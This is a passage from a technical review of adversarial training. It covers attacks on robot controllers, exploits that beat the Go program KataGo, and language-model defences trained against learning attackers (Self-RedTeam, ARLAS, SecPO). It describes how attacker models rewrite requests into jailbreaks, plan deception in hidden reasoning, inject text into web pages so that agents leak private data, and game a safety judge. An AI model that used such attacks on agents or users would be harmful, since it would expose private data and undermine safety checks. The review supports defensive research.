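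Advis was the fastest defence to train. With batches of similar size, it took 1.4 times as long as ordinary PPO, compared with 1.9 times for SA-Reg and 3.9 times for PA-ATLA.

### An attacker that needs tuning

A learned attacker with poorly chosen settings, such as its learning rate, can make a weak agent look robust. Earlier studies typically tested each agent against 30 to 200 learned attackers. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defended agents. The strongest 5% of combinations overlapped little between agents. Settings tuned on one agent therefore give a poor test of another, even when the attacker is retrained against it.

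Which agent looks most robust also depends on how the returns are summarized. In a comparison of five agents, the one with the highest average return over all 432 attackers collapsed against a few of them, while another had a lower average but never collapsed. A real attacker will use whatever works best, so Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest return, or the average return against the most damaging few percent of attackers.

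Such testing takes a lot of computation, about 8,300 processor-hours per robot for the six defences. Randomly sampling attacker settings is a possible shortcut. In a test with Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA, larger samples produced stronger attacks, but samples of up to 56 settings never beat the strongest attack from the full grid.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Schott and colleagues changed the attack strength from moment to moment, so that it stays low on the bridge and rises on open ground. Their rule concerns the best return that an agent could still achieve if it adapted to the attack. For every state s and action a, this return must satisfy

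Q_attacked(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

where Q_clean is the best achievable return without attack and Q_worst is the best achievable return under the strongest attack. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 within reach.

The value of α also determines how readily an agent should take a safer route. Apart from a correction term, the safer route is preferable when its gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times its loss in normal conditions. At α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that lowers the score in normal conditions by 10 points has to raise the worst-case score by more than 15. In a small grid world with dangerous cells, a standard robust planning method avoided the path to the goal, while the version with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

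For larger problems nobody can compute these returns exactly, so Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return for each attack size, using a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the ideal one. The method takes the direction of the attack from a gradient step, then tries 40 sizes and finds the largest that satisfies the rule. It draws the actual size at random, so that 99% of attacks are no larger than this limit and the average attack is about a fifth of it.

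The tests on HalfCheetah began with an agent already trained for 20 million steps, which then trained for 30 million more. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength, but the benefit carried over poorly to much weaker or stronger attacks. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader protection. The reward-preserving agents did best overall with α at 0.6, and values between 0.3 and 0.7 also worked well. Against two simpler attacks, agents trained for a particular strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength but worse at other strengths.

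The evidence is still thin and comes from one robot, with three training runs per setting. The attacks changed only observations, although the theory also covers forces and other changes to the robot's motion. No test used an attacker that learns to plan over a whole episode, the kind that brought several defences in Andam and colleagues' table close to zero.

### A team of robots on a grid

When several robots share a space, one robot's mistake can block another. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without colliding. All four use the same network, and each sees only the 5-by-5 area around itself. Zeros and ones in each observation mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of the goal, and the attacker may shift each value by up to ε.

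Ahmed's method, Adv-PPO, combines attacked observations with SA-Reg and a less compute-intensive penalty on the effect of random noise. It saves the version of the policy that does best under attack, because choosing by success without attacks tended to select an early, fragile version.

Ahmed computes the attacks on observations against a frozen copy of the original policy. He first attacked the current policy, as most adversarial training does, but within a few rounds the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, fell below 0.2. With five possible actions, a policy that chooses one of them 96% of the time has roughly that entropy, so the agents had almost stopped exploring. The SA-Reg term still searches for disturbances against the current policy.

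A second stage adds a loss from a method called MACER. It is based on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common action. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common actions appear with probabilities p_A and p_B, the choice provably can't change under any disturbance shorter than

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. MACER trains the network to increase R.

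The table gives the share of robots that reached their goals. The 21 disturbances include one-step and multi-step gradient attacks and three kinds of random sensor fault. The last two columns come from a separate test that ran PGD from five starting points.

| Training | Clean | Average of 21 disturbances | Worst of 21 | PGD, ε = 0.2 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 72.5% | 42.5% |
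| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adv-PPO, then MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 75.8% |

The rise from 2.5% to 77.5% is the main result, but the starting figure is hard to interpret. Ahmed reports it for an attack that takes a single gradient step at ε = 0.2. PGD with five starting points should be a stronger attack, yet it left the same policy at 72.5% at that ε. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the single step happens to cause more traffic jams, which is possible because both attacks are designed to change each robot's action without measuring the harm to the team. The PGD results support smaller improvements of 10 points at ε = 0.2 and 33 points at ε = 0.3.

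A simpler defense against this threat is to round each observed value to zero or one, whichever is nearer. Clean observations contain only those two values, so rounding would undo any shift of less than 0.5. Ahmed deliberately changed only the training and added no filter, so the result is more useful as evidence about training methods than as a recommendation for robots with this kind of sensor.

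MACER worked only when the policy trained on situations it reached itself. Ahmed also used the MACER loss to train a separate network to copy the Adv-PPO policy from recorded episodes. This network had the largest average R, 0.207 compared with 0.141 for the successful version, but only 57.5% of its robots reached their goals without any attack. Ahmed explains that small differences led the copy into situations missing from the recordings, which it had not learned to handle. A network can therefore look very stable when tested on one recorded observation at a time and still fail at the task.

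### Certified lower bounds on the return

Randomized smoothing can also give a guarantee for the whole return. The agent adds random noise to each observation before acting, so a small disturbance only slightly shifts the distribution of what it sees. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use this to calculate a return that no allowed attack can push the agent below, except for a small chance of sampling error. For one kind of disturbance, with total size ε and noise of standard deviation σ, they bound the shift by

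2Φ( ε / 2σ ) − 1

At ε = σ the bound is 0.38, so if returns range from 0 to 100, the attack can lower the expected return by at most 38 points. At ε = 4σ the bound is 0.95, which allows a loss of up to 95 points, almost the full range.

Li and colleagues asked which kind of training gives the best guarantees. They compared ordinary training with risk-averse training, which maximizes

(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · return) ], with β below zero

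This quantity is lower for policies whose returns vary a lot. A policy whose return is always 10 scores 10. One whose return is 20 or 2 with equal probability has a higher average, 11, but scores only 7.4 at β = −0.1. This training is a natural alternative to adversarial training, but it isn't adversarial itself because it doesn't search for damaging inputs.

Risk-averse policies generally had higher guaranteed returns, especially for large disturbances. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the guarantees improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and then fell at −0.8. A machine maintenance task suggests why. The risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its condition is less likely to delay a necessary repair. A policy that is too risk-averse wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

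The benefit for large disturbances is less impressive than it seems. The Lunar Lander experiments used noise with σ = 0.05 and disturbances of up to 1, or 20σ. A guarantee that weak is probably close to the lowest return the policy ever earns, and risk-averse training works by raising low returns.

The certificate also covers much weaker attackers than those in the MuJoCo tests. Its ε limits the total disturbance over an episode, and the calculation assumes that the attacker applies all of it to the first observation. In the HalfCheetah tests, an attacker could change each of 17 numbers by up to 0.15 at each of 1,000 steps, giving a total disturbance with a Euclidean length of almost 20.

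### Natural changes

Korkmaz argued in 2023 that resistance to worst-case disturbances is the wrong measure of robustness. She tested agents that play Atari games from the screen image, and changed the image in ways that require no knowledge of the agent, such as altering its brightness and contrast, blurring it or rotating it slightly. Ordinarily trained agents withstood these changes better than agents with state-of-the-art adversarial training. If this holds generally, training a robot against a hypothetical attacker may make it less reliable in bad weather.

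Several robust image encoders had the same weakness with fog and contrast changes, which change many pixels together, often by much more than ε. A penalty like SA-Reg may also make the policy ignore fine detail and rely on coarse image features, which a change in contrast could disturb more.

In Ahmed's results, robots trained against gradient attacks also did better than ordinary ones when random noise affected their sensors. This is only a partial counterexample, because random noise changes each value independently, much like the disturbances in training, so it doesn't test the kind of change that Korkmaz used. RARL is a better counterexample, since its policies coped with changes of mass and friction that were absent from training. Its adversary applied forces, which affect a robot's movement in a similar way to a heavier body or a slippery floor.

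Both findings can be true because they concern different disturbances. A developer who expects worn joints or an unfamiliar load has some reason to train against disturbed forces. Training against small pixel changes could make a robot perform worse in fog, and tests against learned attackers wouldn't reveal this.

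## The Go program KataGo against exploiting opponents

The attackers in the control tasks pushed a robot or falsified its observations. In a board game, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the program always sees the true position. These limits should make a strong game program much easier to defend than a robot or an image classifier.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

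KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. It learned by playing against itself (self-play) and training its network to predict the winner and the moves its search found best.

Self-play already resembles adversarial training, because the opponent tries to win every game. In theory, idealized versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Unlike image classification, Go has no inherent trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness.

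### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

An adversarial policy is an opponent that learns to beat one fixed victim, whether or not it can beat anyone else. In RARL, the victim keeps learning too. Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies in 2020, in games between simulated humanoids. Like KataGo, their victims had learned by self-play, but they performed worse than humans, so they might have been vulnerable because they weren't very good.

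In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, starting from random weights, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires running the network on any position, but not seeing its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions with more search.

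The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the team added a rule limiting when KataGo could pass, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a deeper weakness. It won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later put the figure at 10%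 in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. It therefore wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well.

### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

The adversary starts with a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, which has few liberties, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

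Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board that shows how specific the mistake is. Black was winning, but a network they had trained gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. After they changed one stone to break the ring, the network correctly gave White a 1.7% chance.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on both teams, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

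### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding positions with these rings to KataGo's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from such positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting networks and two defences of their own. One defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the other used a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

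The table shows how often attackers won, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets. The last column compares the total compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the total compute used to produce the defended network.

| Defended network | Known attack | Newly trained attack | New attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
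| Added positions, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | About 3% (300) | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

**Added positions.** This defence worked well against the original adversary, which the May 2023 network beat in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against networks with this defence, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

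Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack" on the December 2023 network that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. This lets the adversary rescue an otherwise dead group. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits with 6% of KataGo's compute, but its win rate dropped sharply above about 1,000 visits.

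In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack no longer won any of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring and produced the results in the table's second row.

Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo and an adversary, starting with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but the next adversary usually found another version of the ring attack.

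The final network was still superhuman, though slightly weaker than the original KataGo at ordinary Go, losing 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. The team also trained two adversaries that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games against the final network when it used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096.

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until, at 32,768 visits, it was about as strong as a top professional. It won two of three games against professionals.

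The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary occasionally beat it without further training, and beat it most of the time after being retrained. The 467% in the table overstates the compute needed for the attack, because most of it went into training the original adversary and the transformer itself had trained for only a short time. Retraining the adversary took 73% as much compute as training the transformer.

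Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a purely convolutional network and a mixed one on a million human games. In a test based on 24 games from Wang and colleagues, the ring attack's estimated chance of success was 70.4% against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. This test is static, so it doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

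### Why self-play missed the weakness

In self-play, both sides have the same blind spots. If KataGo wrongly judges a ring to be safe, it has little reason to attack its opponent's rings, so it rarely loses a game that would correct the mistake. Also, a player who tries the ring attack usually loses unless the opponent has this weakness.

One of Tseng and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They trained an adversary that started as a copy of KataGo, and its win rate didn't improve over 50 million training steps. Adversaries with different starting points had made clear progress by then. The copy might have improved with more training, but its skill at Go didn't help it find the weakness.

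More self-play didn't fix the problem either. The vision transformer became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as it grew stronger.

Self-play can't be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and was vulnerable too. Strong human players probably don't build many such rings, so both kinds of training may contain too few examples of them. Self-play can also miss important positions unrelated to this attack. Early versions of KataGo misplayed a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger until its developers added examples by hand. Tseng and colleagues' transformer trained without those examples, and it misplayed the same opening in the only game it lost out of three against a professional.

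Tseng and colleagues suggest methods for training against several different opponents, which might expose more weaknesses. The concern about undiscovered weaknesses also applies to language models that learn by self-play.

### Why known attacks didn't teach a general defence

A human who understands one ring attack can defend against nearly all of them by capturing the group inside. KataGo had to learn this defense from examples, and apparently learned particular shapes instead of the general rule. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it. These changes made little difference to a human, but they beat a network that had learned to resist the previous version. Howe and colleagues' text classifiers had a similar problem when an attacker moved a harmful string from the end of a text to the start.

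The training had some general effect. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network used almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary's rings varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence left fewer shapes that worked. But the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, despite never having trained against it, so the different defences had left some of the same weaknesses.

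### Did the defences make attacks more expensive?

A defence that doesn't stop every attack can still be useful if it makes attacks take too much compute or effort. Wang and colleagues found that adversaries needed more compute for each gain in win rate after KataGo had trained on ring positions, and suggested that much more of this training might make attacks impractical. The two outside adversaries in the nine-round experiment support this argument, since neither could win more than 5% of games at 4,096 visits. Pelrine also needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the newer ring attacks.

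However, the compute needed for a successful attack didn't rise steadily. Attackers can build on earlier attacks, just as defenders build on earlier networks. Starting from the same older adversary, Tseng and colleagues needed 1,098 days of computation on one V100, a data-centre chip, to beat the December 2023 network. They needed only 293 to beat the May 2024 network, which had trained on more attacks. That is 0.7% of the compute used to train the May network, or about three days on 100 chips. They think the run against the December network was slow partly by chance, because it settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

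The compute used to train each adversary is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs. An adversary's progress during training is also hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred chip-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo used extensive search.

The compute needed to find attacks also limits the defender. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 5,114 chip-days to train adversaries, about 18 times the 282 they used to train KataGo to resist them. Training against a known attack takes little compute, but a defender has to find many attacks because an attacker needs only one that still works. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster search, perhaps over the network's internal vectors, would let defenders train against many more attacks.

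The defences offer some protection when KataGo can search deeply and the attacker has no earlier adversary to build on. But neither condition would stop a determined attacker, because the strongest ring attacks work even at 65,536 visits and the attackers' game records are public.

### Newer KataGo networks

The latest network Tseng and colleagues tested was the one from May 2024. KataGo's training log lists a larger type of network from the same month and a still larger one from April 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, describes a newer transformer-based KataGo network in its announcement *Transformers are here*. The announcement reports stronger play but doesn't mention robustness, and Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that a transformer removes the weakness.

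The ratings in KataGo's log can't settle the question because they come from games between KataGo networks, which could all share a weakness that none of them exploits.

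## Language models trained together with a learning attacker

One language model, the attacker, writes prompts, and another, the defender, answers them. The attacker performs the inner search and earns reward when its prompts make the defender fail. The outer update rewards the defender for safe and useful replies. RARL uses the same scheme, except that its adversary applies forces instead of writing text. The two models have different jobs, whereas KataGo learned by playing both sides of the same game.

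### From taking turns to learning together

In 2022 Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed chat model. A year later Ge and colleagues published MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming), in which the attacker and the defender both improved. In each round the attacker wrote prompts for the current defender. The attacker then learned to imitate its own successful prompts, and the defender learned to imitate its own safe and helpful replies.

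*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) added reinforcement learning to the attacker's training. The attacker first learned to paraphrase harmful requests and turn them into jailbreaks, then trained with PPO on 40,000 rewritten prompts.

When the attacker and defender take turns training, each trains against a fixed opponent and can overfit to that opponent's current behavior. Several newer methods update both throughout training. In *MAGIC*, for example, an attacker repeatedly rewrites a request while the defender learns to recognize and refuse the rewritten versions.

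### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both attacker and defender. Its method, Self-RedTeam, gives the model a request and tells it to rewrite it to mislead the defender. The model then answers the rewritten request under the defender's instructions. Half of the original requests are harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files, and the other half only sound harmful, such as one for a program that reads public government files.

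A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for a harmless or harmful reply, and another for refusing correctly or incorrectly. The attacker gets the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the totals are:

| Rewritten prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
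| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

On an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages a reward of 1, while one that always responds correctly averages 2. If every prompt were harmful, both would average 2, and training would not favor the useful one. The attacker's training pushes it toward this outcome, because harmful prompts can earn it more reward. The attacker therefore gets an additional reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Half of the requests also go to the defender unaltered.

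In either role, the model writes out its reasoning before acting. The opponent doesn't see this text and the judge doesn't score it, so the attacker can plan a deception without revealing it.

The update first computes a score for each token t in an output:

Aₜ = R − β · Σ log( p(yᵢ | earlier tokens) / p₀(yᵢ | earlier tokens) ), for i = t, …, T

R is the total reward, T is the last token, and p₀ is the model before training. The sum penalizes drift from p₀, with β = 0.01. Self-RedTeam then rescales the scores separately for attacks and defences and makes a PPO-style update. It separates them because the same weights learn both roles, which have opposite rewards. If the defender usually wins, almost every attack would score below a shared average and almost every defence above it. Comparing attacks only with other attacks still identifies the better ones.

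### What the equilibrium proof assumes

In its basic form, the game is

min over π_A max over π_D of E[ r(prompt, reply) ]

where π_A and π_D are the attacker's and defender's policies. The reward r is −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two policies reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe.

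To prove this, suppose the defender in an equilibrium pair gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender's average reward to −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair wasn't an equilibrium.

"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee depends on how accurately that model judges safety. The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, and it doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. KataGo's self-play has a similar theoretical guarantee, but it did not find the ring attack.

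The rewards for format and for preserving intent aren't part of the zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on the policies each side may use and argue that the theorem still holds. However, one of these limits forbids refusing harmless requests, while the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, so the argument doesn't yet cover the game they trained on.

### Self-play against fixed prompts

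The table gives results for Qwen2.5 14B. The first four columns show attack success rates on collections of ready-made jailbreaks. The AlpacaEval column shows the win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions. "Conversations" means training also included ordinary requests with the original model's answers.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest: harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
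|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed prompts, conversations | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, conversations | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Models trained through self-play resisted jailbreaks better than models trained on fixed prompts in seven of the eight comparisons. Adding conversations to the self-play training restored the quality of ordinary answers, but the models lost some of their resistance to jailbreaks.

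Liu and colleagues call the fixed prompts static attacks, but they describe the data as plain harmful and harmless requests without any jailbreak wording. The gap in this comparison may therefore come from having jailbreaks in training at all, whether or not the attacker keeps learning. Training a defender on stored prompts from an earlier self-play run would separate the two effects.

Self-RedTeam also lowered the success rates of adaptive attacks, which are a harder test. On the 14B model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 33 of 50 requests, down from 38. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may be why it helped so little against X-Teaming.

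### Games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains from anything that hurts the defender, including damage that no real attacker would want. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games* (Paulus et al., 2025) instead trains the two sides in a non-zero-sum game. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) goes further and trains agents to collaborate for safety.

The line between the two kinds of game is blurred in practice. Self-RedTeam's extra rewards already make its totals non-zero-sum. ARLAS, a method for web agents, has the same mismatch between its description and its rewards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, call it zero-sum, but both sides can lose:

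| Outcome | Attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private information | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

This seems sensible, because an attacker that earned +1 whenever the task failed could win by cluttering the page with confusing text and never learn to steal anything. The agent's −1 for failure also stops it from protecting the user's data by doing nothing.

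### ARLAS: an attacker that writes injections

ARLAS trains two separate models, an attacker and an agent, in BrowserGym, a simulated web environment that presents pages as text. The agent's prompt includes invented private details, such as an address and a password. At every step, the attacker writes an injection, the software inserts it at a random line of the page, and the agent chooses an action. The episode ends if that action contains any of the private details.

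An untrained attacker almost never succeeds, so reinforcement learning would have little to work with. Wang and colleagues therefore started both models on successful examples from 10,000 episodes played by larger models. After that, each update compares a group of episodes on the same task and scores each one by

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If the four episodes in a group earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1, each success scores 0.58 and the failure scores −1.73. Training skips groups in which every episode ended the same way.

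As in RARL, the two sides could cycle through the same strategies, in this case because the agent forgets how to resist an old attack while learning to resist a new one. To prevent this, ARLAS keeps every earlier version of the attacker and draws one at random for each of the agent's training episodes. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, so it can't earn rewards with attacks that work only on old versions.

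The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B leaked information on test tasks it hadn't seen in training.

| Attacker | Original agent | After imitation | After 15 rounds of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| After imitation | 16% | 22% | 11% |
| After 5 rounds | 29% | 30% | 19% |
| After 10 rounds | 44% | 45% | 25% |
| After 15 rounds | 55% | 53% | 37% |

Reinforcement learning made the attacker stronger and the agent more resistant, though the final attacker still succeeded more than a third of the time. The agent's task success without attacks rose from 38% to 56%, and most of that gain came from imitation.

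The population of old attackers had a modest effect. In a separate comparison, the average leak rate over four attackers was 19% for the original agent, 15% for ARLAS without the population and 12% for full ARLAS. An agent trained against injections from an evolutionary search also averaged 15%.

Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, object that ARLAS improves security on AgentDojo by only about 1%, even against weak static attacks. Wang and colleagues describe the attack success rate as significantly lower on both AgentDojo and BrowserGym. Both descriptions could be accurate if the original rate on AgentDojo was already low, leaving little room for improvement. Similarly, in BrowserGym the agent gained nothing against the untrained attacker but 18 points against the strongest one. ARLAS trained only in BrowserGym, so AgentDojo also tests transfer. The 1% figure is therefore a poor measure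 of what the method can do in its training environment, but it is a concern for anyone who wants to use the agent elsewhere. SecPO also trained outside AgentDojo, and it reduced the success rate of static attacks there from 26.9% to 0%, though on a larger model.

Chen and colleagues mention one other such method, CoER, which simulates attacks learned by reinforcement learning. Newer work covers more kinds of attacks and settings. In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker constructs whole tasks that expose weaknesses in an agent's use of tools. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents against adaptive injections inside a model that simulates the web.

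### Repeated tricks, refusals, gamed rewards and cost

A learning attacker tends to repeat whatever works. In examples from *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, the attacker turned two different starting prompts into the same question about disposing of a body. With an added reward for diversity, it turned them into questions about drugs and bomb-making. In Self-RedTeam, variety comes from training the defender as well, because the attacker stops being rewarded for a trick once the defender has learned to resist it. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. PIPETTE addresses the same problem with an explicit bonus for new strategies. Neither approach rules out a weakness that attacker and defender share, and Self-RedTeam may be especially vulnerable to this because both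 roles use the same weights.

The harmless prompts were the main reason Self-RedTeam did not refuse everything, but hidden reasoning also helped. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model answered 93.6% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, compared with 52.8% for a version without the reasoning. In the same study, the Llama model trained with latent adversarial training answered 0.4% of XSTest's plain harmless requests, compared with about 95% for Self-RedTeam. Hu and colleagues report a much higher figure for latent adversarial training, which suggests that the method's settings explain part of this gap.

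Rewards can also go wrong when both sides learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. To check for this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with a different judge and scored it with WildGuard. It did better than the WildGuard-trained version on eight of 11 safety measures, which is good evidence that the gains don't depend on one judge's quirks, though two judges could still make the same mistakes. *ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, searches for prompts on which a language model and its reward model both fail. ARLAS matches strings instead of using a judge, but this would miss a password that the agent had encoded or spelled backwards.

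Chen and colleagues consider training an attacker alongside the defender almost infeasible outside the largest AI companies, so SecPO uses existing models to search for injections. Self-RedTeam is a counterexample for jailbreaks. Each run took two to four hours on four H200 chips, or 8 to 16 chip-hours, compared with 288 chip-hours for SecPO's training of Llama 3.1 8B. Using one model for both roles needs no extra memory, and self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts. The objection is stronger for agents, because each training example can involve many steps and two models have to act at each step.

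### Perturbing the agent instead of its input

In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents to withstand changes to their own network. Developers often compress a model before using it, by removing parts of the network (pruning) or storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization). Agents trained by reinforcement learning can be very sensitive to compression. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer cut an agent's success rate from 57.0% to 2.3%.

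Their method, SPrPO, needs no attacker. During training it multiplies each channel's value by 1 + ξ, where ξ is random noise with standard deviation

σ = ρ · m · S^(−α/2)

S measures how strongly noise in that channel affects the training objective, m estimates how much the policy is still improving, and ρ and α are settings. At α = 1, a channel with four times the sensitivity gets half as much noise.

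Sensitive channels are protected because noise makes the benefit of an update unpredictable. Wang and colleagues prove that an update helps with probability at least 1 − β if a lower bound on its average benefit is at least √((1 − β)/β) times the standard deviation of the benefit. For a probability of at least 90%, this factor is 3.

They compared SPrPO with ordinary training, equal noise in every channel, and SAM, which moves the channels in the direction that most increases the loss. The table gives success rates on WebShop for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

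| Training | Unchanged model | Random noise | 20% of channels removed | 40% of weights removed | 6-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0% | 18.7% | 2.3% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| Equal noise | 50.6% | 17.9% | 0.3% | 34.3% | 39.8% |
| SAM | 52.3% | 15.2% | 0.6% | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| SPrPO | 60.0% | 30.1% | 12.4% | 50.2% | 55.7% |

SPrPO preserved much more of the agent's ability after quantization, but the agent still lost most of it after heavy pruning. The improvement on the unchanged model was within the variation between training runs.

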